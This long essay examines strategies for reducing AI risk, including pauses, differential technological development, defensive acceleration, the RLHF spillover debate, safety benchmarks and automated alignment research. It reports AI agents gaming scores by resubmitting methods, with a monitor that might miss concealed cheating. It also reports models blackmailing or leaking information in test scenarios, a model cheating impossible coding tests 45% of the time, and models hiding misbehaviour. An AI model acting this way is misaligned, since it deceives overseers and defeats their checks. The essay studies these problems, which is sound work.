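Using the earlier figures, a 1% chance that a five-year pause becomes permanent raises the required reduction in AI risk from 0.45 to about 1.4 percentage points. A 5% chance raises it to 5.2 points. At a 10% chance, no five-year pause can pass the test, because it would have to remove more than the entire risk from AI, which is also 10%.

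Grace finds the fear of a permanent halt so implausible that she struggles to answer it. Bostrom takes it more seriously because the people with influence over AI may always be fairly young and healthy, which would give them a personal reason to wait a few more decades. By then, a new group with the same reason to wait would be in charge. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a single dominant power or an international body with broad control over timing.

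Strict worldwide enforcement of a treaty pausing advanced AI prevents careless developers from overtaking careful ones, but it removes the competition that would eventually end the pause. It could also leave behind an authority powerful enough to become a worldwide tyranny. One partial solution is an agreement that expires after a few years unless its members renew it.

The stagnation argument also assumes that a ban could last extremely long, which is hard to reconcile with the technological completion conjecture. If natural disasters are the only threat, humanity would have about a million years on average to lift the ban, based on Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 risk per century. Humanity's own weapons could make that time much shorter, so the argument is more worrying for someone who thinks civilisation is fragile without AI. The argument may also be wrong that people could never settle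 other stars by slower means. These replies make permanent stagnation less likely but don't rule it out, and even a chance of a few percent is enough to matter.

### The calls of 2026

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded that July, Ord argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. He would also immediately ban any AI system if people can't monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

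Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Haggstrom had criticised along with Bostrom for accelerationism, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

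Grace guessed in 2022 that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies of the danger would produce a decent slowdown. The response to Amodei's essay gives that guess only limited support. The companies made firm promises only about inspection, which might reveal a reason to stop but doesn't itself slow anything down. Coordination on pace, which would require a greater sacrifice from them, still depended on other people. OpenAI did pause some training later that month, but after an incident with one of its own AI agents.

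Not everyone agreed that a slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied the whole industry didn't have to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. Axios reported that after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Outside audits and a channel between governments could make a later pause easier to verify, but neither commits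 anyone to build AI more slowly.

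## Differential technological development: changing the order of arrival

A pause works best when every leading developer joins it, and in 2026 they had not agreed to one. Supporters of differential technological development accept that a dangerous technology will probably arrive eventually, and they try to have the technologies that reduce its dangers ready first. A single laboratory or charity can start this work without anyone else's consent.

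### Bostrom's principle and its later versions

The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, and very hard to enforce a complete ban on anything that people can build without rare materials or big factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild. He suggested that people can instead influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. In biotechnology, for instance, they should promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

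He also wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence, though he later warned about it. He reasoned that humanity will have to face its dangers at some point, and that a superintelligence could then help against other dangers, whereas advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. For example, if each had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when it arrived, and a safe superintelligence removed the danger from nanotechnology, humanity's chance of surviving both would be 90% with superintelligence first and 81% (0.9 × 0.9) with nanotechnology first.

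That example keeps the risk from AI at 10% in both cases, although safety researchers would have more time if nanotechnology came first. When the two risks are equal, the extra time can't make up the difference unless it makes AI perfectly safe. But if the risk from nanotechnology is only 2%, it's better for superintelligence to come later if the extra time cuts the risk from AI to below about 8.2%. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a position in between. It treats AI as probably the most dangerous invention still to come, so another year before superintelligence might reduce the total risk even if nobody can delay the other inventions. A delay of several centuries probably wouldn't, because the other inventions would arrive in the meantime.

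Bostrom applied the principle to AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues then adapted it for people who fund and regulate research in *Differential technology development* (2022). They proposed changing when technologies arrive so that one can reduce the risks of another. They first called this a principle of responsible innovation, but their revised paper more modestly calls it one lens among others and no substitute for wider governance. The journal article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the core of the idea under a new name.

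### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues sort the technologies worth hurrying by how they reduce risk. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Category | How it reduces risk | Example | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Carbon capture at a coal-fired power station | Training that gives an AI the goals its makers intend |
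| Defensive technology | Leaves the dangerous technology as it is but limits the harm | Encryption that a quantum computer can't break | Software repairs that leave a hostile AI nothing to exploit |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | Tools that advise people, in place of agents that act alone |

The categories also differ in whose cooperation they need. A safety technology works only if the people who run the dangerous technology install it and use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on his paper with Sandbrink, reports that the armed forces resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros. A substitute needs customers to choose it. A defensive technology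 works without the attacker's cooperation, so it is the natural choice against a careless AI developer who ignores others' safety methods.

Encryption is the clearest current case, because the threat is well understood and the remedy addresses it directly. A powerful enough quantum computer could crack nearly all the encryption in use today, and the US National Security Agency, Google and others are rushing to install replacements before anyone has such a computer. The replacements need to be ready well in advance, since a spy can copy encrypted messages now and crack them later.

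### The precedent of low-emission energy

Sandbrink and colleagues take their main precedent from energy. Governments and companies supported solar power for decades while it was far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. They did so at first because they worried that fossil fuels would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. According to Swanson's law, the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by about 89%.

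This explains how early support could change the timing so much. When the world has made one gigawatt of solar panels, making one more doubles the total, but after a thousand gigawatts the next doubling takes another thousand. Subsidies lowered prices while the industry was tiny for far less money than the same cuts would have taken later, and the cheaper panels attracted customers whose purchases lowered prices again.

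Solar power is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because it arrived after coal. Its supporters shortened the time the world will go on burning coal. That is still very valuable because climate damage builds up gradually, and *Differential technology development* notes that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. But if an AI system can seize power, a method for controlling it that arrives a year later may be useless.

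Sandberg borrows three conditions under which a technical fix for a social problem tends to succeed: the fix acts directly on the cause, people can agree on whether it has worked, and researchers can improve a technical core that already exists. Solar power meets all three, and it is easy to tell whether a solar panel works. Alignment research acts on the cause, but researchers have no agreed test of whether a very capable AI has the right goals.

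Substitutes also carry risks. *The low‐carbon risk society* describes twelve risk trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles, and making buildings energy-efficient. A funder who counts only the risk that a technology removes will overrate it, though few people would conclude from these trade-offs that the world should have stayed with coal.

### Foreseeing the effects and moving the dates

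The approach works only if somebody can foresee which technologies will increase or reduce risk, and somebody can change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", which is a cautious claim given that the whole strategy depends on them.

Inventors and officials have badly misjudged what new technologies would do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber.

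Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, they could tell it would be more destructive. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves by small steps or spreads slowly. By that standard, people could foresee that better language models would lead to better scams. But AI is about as general as a technology can be, and Sandberg warns that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed.

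The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably each brought a technology forward by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget at a time when it feared a rival. Smaller sums usually achieve the most in neglected fields, though some technologies follow an S-shaped curve and need heavy investment before they improve much.

Many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another, so chance strongly influences the order in which they arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to cross the oceans before they invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. AI safety and AI capability are much less independent than ships and vaccines, because researchers develop both on the same models and often in the same companies. That makes it harder to speed up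 or delay one without affecting the other.

### A model of the timing

What matters in this strategy is the margin, the time by which adequate safety methods arrive before the dangerous capability they are meant for. The margin is negative if they arrive after it. Let m be its average in months, and s its standard deviation, a measure of how uncertain it is. If some project brings the safety methods forward by a months and also brings the danger forward by b months, and if the uncertainty follows a bell curve, then

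chance that safety comes first = Φ((m + a − b)/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its middle. The letter b stands for spillover, the speed-up in dangerous capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect.

If safety arrives on average 12 months after the danger, with a standard deviation of 24 months in the gap, it comes first with a probability of 31%. Bringing safety forward by 3 months raises this to 35%. If the same work also brings the danger forward by 2 months, the probability is only 32%, and if it brings the danger forward by 3 months, the probability stays at 31%. The size of such spillovers in practice is a separate, empirical question.

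The benefit of the same 3 months, with no spillover, varies a lot with the starting point.

| Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance that safety comes first | Chance with safety 3 months earlier | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 months | 12 months | 16% | 23% | 6.8 |
| −12 months | 24 months | 31% | 35% | 4.5 |
| −12 months | 60 months | 42% | 44% | 2.0 |
| 0 months | 24 months | 50% | 55% | 5.0 |
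| −48 months | 24 months | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.8 |

Small speed-ups in safety methods help most when the methods and the danger are expected to arrive at about the same time. Somebody who expects safety methods to come four years late has little reason to spend a career making them arrive three months sooner, and more reason to ask for a long delay. In the formula, delaying the danger by three months does as much good as bringing safety forward by three months.

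This holds only if safety research continues during the delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds this into its model of pauses, where the value of each month depends on the share of effort that goes into safety. In that model, even computing power used for safety can advance capabilities. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives another reason to slow the spread of a new technology: its harms may be harder to reduce once people use it widely.

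Disaster doesn't always follow when a safety method arrives after the capability it addresses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new capabilities with the time needed to assess and respond to them. It notes that a response can take longer than that interval without leaving anyone exposed, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back the system until the new safeguards are ready. But a safety method that arrives on time may also go unused. So the 31% is the chance of having the method in time, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe could be higher or lower.

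In this model, a general speed-up of science does not change the chance that safety comes first. If all research on AI went twice as fast, the average margin would shrink to −6 months and the standard deviation to 12 months, but the chance would still be 31%.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a more optimistic result with a different model, in which large organisations have the newest capabilities and the danger comes from small organisations that are T years behind. If capabilities grow at a yearly rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)^T, so faster science makes people safer without any effort to change the order in which technologies arrive. With a gap of ten years, doubling g from 2% to 4% raises the ratio by 21%. If AI gives small organisations half of the capabilities that normally only large ones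 have, the same doubling raises the ratio by 9%. If AI gives them all of those capabilities, the doubling has no effect on the ratio.

That is a reasonable model of a terrorist group trying to catch up with government biologists. It is a poor model of the danger from a misaligned AI, because such an AI would probably come from one of the large organisations trusted with the newest capabilities in the model. It also assumes that the gap stays at ten years however fast science moves.

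### Forethought's proposal for AI

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies the principle within AI. It recommends speeding up the development of tools that help people foresee problems, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, and tools that help them cooperate, such as automated negotiators and systems that verify treaties. It also recommends speeding up tools that address particular risks, such as those that automate safety research or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Forethought thinks that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be making this a focus, and that the share could later exceed half.

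All of these are applications, or particular uses of AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes them from paradigms, the underlying ways of building AI. Agents assembled from language models that reason in readable steps are easier for people to check than agents trained as a single opaque whole, so someone might prefer the first paradigm. In principle, one can speed up the safer applications and paradigms or slow down the riskier ones, for instance by taxing a paradigm that nobody can inspect.

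Forethought thinks work on paradigms has more potential for lasting change than work on applications, because engineers build on whatever foundations are available. It still concentrates on applications because some paradigms may win regardless of what outsiders do, rich companies develop most paradigms, and advancing any paradigm may speed up AI as a whole more than building one application would.

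It proposes four ways to bring an application forward:

- Collect the data that it needs, and design tests that show how well it performs. Developers of a tool that catches mistakes in decisions, for instance, could use a large collection of past mistakes.
- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work, so that an existing model does the task better.
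- Persuade AI companies and governments to give the application more computing power, which will matter more as AI systems take over research.
- Remove obstacles to adoption, by improving the interface, for example, or by preparing public institutions to use the tool.

Forethought prefers speeding up some technologies to slowing down others, for two reasons. Speeding up causes less conflict, since almost nobody objects to better pandemic monitoring, while many people have money or hopes invested in the technologies that others want to slow down. It is also easier, because one successful project is enough. If ten funders consider a valuable safety project, and each independently has a 20% chance of backing it, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. If ten companies must all agree to delay something, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, there is an 11% chance that they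 all will. Sandberg makes the same argument by reversing the unilateralist's curse, though the curse still applies if the project is a mistake.

Sandbrink and colleagues do not rule out delay, but in a passage quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, they write that it may be difficult unless one developer, or a few that coordinate, lead the field. In 2026, AI has several leading developers in two rival countries.

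### Why a head start may not last

Forethought expects strong and lasting speed-ups to be rare and describes three ways they can fail. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity funds something that customers also want, it may merely replace private investment that would have happened anyway. Or AI may later become so good at programming that anyone can repeat the charity's work in an afternoon, which Forethought calls swamping.

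The work can also become irrelevant. Developers spent years on older translation software before deep learning made it obsolete. Scaffolding is especially vulnerable, because it is built for one generation of models and the next may not need it. Good datasets tend to last longer.

A temporary head start can still be valuable if it comes at the right moment. Suppose a project puts a safety tool six months ahead, and competition halves this lead every year. The lead gives six months of margin if the danger arrives immediately, but only six weeks if it arrives two years later. So a project whose effects fade quickly is a bet on when the danger will come. Forethought suggests choosing applications that the market neglects, and work that AI can't easily speed up, such as experiments that have to wait for living things to grow. It also hopes that some head starts will compound, as solar power's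 did. For instance, an early tool might collect data that makes the next one better.

Forethought says that even a small boost could reverse the order in which key capabilities arrive. Speeding up safety work by three months reverses the order only if safety would otherwise have come less than three months late. In the timing model, with the original figures, the chance of that is 4.5%. When an existential catastrophe is at stake, a 4.5% chance justifies a great deal of effort, but a funder should expect most projects of this kind not to change the order, because safety would have come in time anyway or would still come too late.

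The advice to choose neglected applications also has a drawback. Some useful tools are neglected because nobody is eager to use them, and a treaty-verification system doesn't help if the two governments won't install it. Automated safety research has the opposite problem. AI companies badly want systems that can do AI research, so outsiders may add little, and the same systems can improve capabilities.

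### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another version in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he illustrated his view with a traveller chased by a bear along a road that forks towards a bright castle and a dark one. Both standing still and running without looking at the signs would put the traveller in danger.

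In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines defensive acceleration as building technologies that favour defence over attack, without giving more power to central authorities. He wants defences against physical attacks, diseases, hacking and misinformation. He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. In his example, pocket air testers detect the virus within a day of its identification, filters and ventilation already slow its spread, and open instructions let any modern medical facility make a vaccine. The virus is gone after two months, though only 60% of people have followed even the basic advice.

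Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly in his distrust of whoever is in charge. Bostrom put surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, and favoured security research by countries "we identify as responsible". Buterin thinks the danger often comes from central authorities. He mentions the possibility that government-funded research caused the covid pandemic, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He therefore prefers tools that keep people safe even if the wrong people, or the wrong AIs, are in power. He is also less willing than Sandbrink and colleagues to slow anything down, because he thinks delay does harm and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

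Buterin found one criticism of his original essay especially persuasive: if powerful AI is only a few years away, there isn't enough time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow down the danger. He responded with two proposals. The first is to make people legally liable for the damage AI does, starting with users and extending to the companies that offer or develop it. He also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to improve security.

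If liability isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Each industrial AI chip could have a component that stops it from running unless three international bodies all sign a weekly authorisation. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so no government could shut down its rivals and exempt its own army. Consumer laptops would be unaffected.

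In the timing model, a delay of one to two years looks far better than a three-month head start. If the delay completely stopped progress towards the danger while safety research continued at full speed, the chance that safety comes first would rise from 31% to between 50% and 69%. The real gain would be smaller, because safety researchers would lose most of their computing power too. Buterin hopes that urgency would make up for this, and thinks a year of wartime effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

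The plan fits awkwardly with the rest of his philosophy. Any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of power to give an institution he would normally distrust. He calls both liability and the hardware limit stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He wants to use the time to build defences that no authority has to maintain.

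### Gaps in the defences, and defences that help attackers

Those defences may never be complete. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on them because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If a hostile AI has five independent ways to attack and the defence against each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 59%. If one of the five has only a 20% chance of holding, the overall chance drops to 13%, and perfecting the other four would raise it only to 20%. Efforts to speed up defensive technologies should therefore start with the weakest defence, which may be too dull to attract investors.

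A successful defence can also make attack more attractive. A country that can shoot down every incoming missile has less reason to fear retaliation if it strikes first. Sandberg traces the idea of differential development to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught cities how to withstand sieges in order to discourage wars of conquest. But a ruler with an impregnable city could have sent more of his soldiers to fight abroad.

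A tool meant to reduce risk may also increase it. Researchers have proposed vaccines that spread through wild animals, which could stop a disease before it reaches people, but the skills needed to make one could also help somebody design a harmful virus. Forethought admits that tools for cooperation could help a small group seize power. It also worries about tools that let people make binding commitments, because an extortionist could use them to make a threat believable, and humanity could use them to lock in a choice before it is wise enough to choose well.

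*Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. An air filter comes close, because it is hard to use one to hurt anyone. AI offers few clear cases. A system that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its computers or help a criminal break into them, so its effect depends on who gets it first and how quickly they act.

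## Whether AI safety can advance without advancing capability

Developing a safety method three months sooner helps only if the same work speeds up dangerous AI by less than three months. Safety research can speed up dangerous AI directly, by making systems more capable, or indirectly, by making them so profitable that companies spend more on the next ones. People who worry about the indirect effect often cite the training method behind ChatGPT.

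### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a language model that can already continue a piece of text. People look at pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices, typically with the formula

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

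If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF as alignment research from 2017 to 2020, and in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) he still stood by that decision. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make its language models follow instructions. According to the programming-education site freeCodeCamp, that work pioneered techniques that later became a core part of ChatGPT.

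A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. If so, safety researchers had removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots. The critic estimated that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and that training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. He expected that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that the public would have found out how good language models had become, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

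Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they first seemed to. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, and guessed that it would bring AGI forward by a week or two. He thought that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most spending on AI. The critic also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would mean that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

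Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly towards users that the critic called it "economically unviable". Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, Sydney's behaviour would support the view that RLHF made chatbots into usable products, though one bad chatbot doesn't show that no simpler method could have worked.

These estimates cover only the spillover, but whether the research was worthwhile also depends on how much sooner it makes adequate safety methods available, which is even harder to judge. Christiano argues that it gave researchers practical experience they will need for later alignment methods, and that a field that avoided everything useful to AI companies would struggle to put its ideas into practice. But he admits that the follow-up methods he had hoped for needed models about a hundred times larger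 than he expected, so researchers could have waited.

He thinks a stronger complaint against safety researchers is that they helped to train large language models at all. Some of OpenAI's early work on scaling up these models came from a safety team that Dario Amodei started. Its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take them and their concerns seriously.

### Which safety tests improve with capability

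In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to distinguish safety from capability by measurement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most from model to model, known as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, so they used it as a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are the same, −100% if they are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated.

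Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates with them that strongly measures much the same thing. In the table, a higher test score always means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
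| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to make it help with something harmful | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
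| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests rose strongly with capability. Whether a safety property seemed to improve with capability could also depend on how it was measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90%. But the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, also rewards accuracy. Lower scores are better, and the first model gets 0.24 while the second gets 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20% for a purer measure of calibration error.

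These correlations compare different models, so they can't show that working on a property makes AI more capable. A high correlation suggests that the property will improve as models grow, which leaves less for safety researchers to add. A negative correlation suggests that the property will get worse as models grow unless somebody works on it. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that measures nothing would also have one.

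The models in the study are now old, and most were small. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether the record of an agent's actions shows something unsafe. Accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 71% with scores on a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 16% with those scores. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main score.

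Which models were safest depended on the benchmark. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records. Among the first seven models, these two abilities seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −64%, but among all 18 the correlation was 2%. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark and call their analysis exploratory. Even so, that change is a good reason to distrust claims about safety and capability that rest on a handful of models.

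Some dangers do seem to grow with capability. In the same research, more knowledgeable models tended to blackmail people or leak information more often in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes similar reports from several benchmarks, without independently checking them. It also finds that adding safety instructions to a prompt usually reduces unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

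Training aimed at a particular problem looks more promising. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that such training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. This is the most direct evidence that safety can improve separately from capability, because the improvement came from work on safety.

### Ten repairs by automated researchers

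AI systems can now do some of this training research themselves. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended this automated research to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks.

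For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. A monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers, and then the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents then shared what they had learned and tried again, repeating the cycle for up to 48 hours.

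The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes a method that does poorly on one test. A method that achieves 60% of the possible improvement on two tests and 10% on a third scores 33%, whereas the ordinary average would be 43%. If it achieves nothing on the third, it scores zero.

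The agents improved all ten behaviours. For each one, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement on deception, and the humans 20%.

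The contest favored the AI, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can produce many promising methods for people to refine. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

They also rejected any method that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. So the study shows that safety can improve without much loss of these abilities, but this check would not have caught a method that made a model more dangerous. The agents could also contribute to capability research, because someone could replace the safety tests with tests of programming or persuasion and use much the same system to make AI more capable.

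In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72%. That version needed only about 2,400 training examples. If weaker models can reliably improve stronger ones in this way, safety research could speed up along with capability.

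But people already knew how to measure all ten failures. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. Nobody tested whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. They made little effort to hide it, and the monitor might miss cheating that was concealed more carefully.

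### What is hard to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggested in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. For instance, a model that hides its misbehaviour may look safer when it isn't. They don't measure whether safety is in fact harder to speed up.

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, automation could lengthen the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and adequate safety methods. Suppose that at today's pace, the capability would arrive in 24 months and the safety methods in 36. If AI makes capability research three times as fast and safety research only one and a half times as fast, the capability arrives in 8 months and the safety methods in 24. The gap grows from 12 months to 16, even though both kinds of research have sped up.

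*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference might persist. Researchers can train a more capable model, test it and try again, but they can't safely release a possibly hostile superintelligence to see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves. Training an AI on human approval may also teach it to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

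Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that they share an assumption that would make them all miss the flaw, that chance is at least 5%. Studies by copies of one AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

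This is a serious objection to handing alignment over to AI, even if the AI is honest, but a much weaker one to using AI on problems like sycophancy, where people can check the result. Chen and colleagues share some of the concern and worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chan and colleagues point out that automation could also make research easier to supervise, because AI systems leave detailed logs and people can monitor them constantly.

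### Software flaws and who finds them first

Cyber security is a harder case because finding a software flaw helps both attackers and defenders. *Safetywashing* found that knowledge useful for cyber attacks was almost as strongly correlated with general capability as knowledge useful for biological weapons. Developers can't easily train a model to find flaws only for defenders, so they try to control who uses it.

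Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to AI models that could also help attackers. A developer can promote a weak tool to everyone, limit a stronger one to vetted users, and keep the most dangerous ones from nearly everybody. Refusing everyone would leave defenders exposed to attackers who use stolen or openly available models. The best early users are people whose repairs protect many others, such as maintainers of widely used open-source software. If a hospital has no security experts, the developer could run a test attack on its systems and report the weaknesses without handing over the model.

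How much a head start helps depends on how many flaws defenders can fix. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker who gets the same AI later has a 5% chance of finding each one.

| Flaws fixed before the attacker gets the AI | Chance that the attacker finds at least one of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 40% |
| 99 | 5% |

An attacker needs only one flaw, so fixing half of them barely helps, but fixing nearly all of them helps enormously. Early access therefore helps defenders most when a program has a limited number of flaws and its maintainers can repair them quickly. It helps least with old equipment that never gets updates, where a published repair can even show attackers what to look for. Defenders have little time, because openly available models are estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

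AI developers already place some restrictions on their models, such as safeguards against writing malware. But as of 2025 these mostly aimed to prevent misuse, and developers often set them without considering which defenders could safely use the same abilities.

Vetting users doesn't make the model itself trustworthy. Claude Opus 4.7 by default tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, according to a figure that Bowkis and colleagues cite. A model that takes such shortcuts could damage a defender's own systems, so fuller access needs close monitoring as well as vetting.

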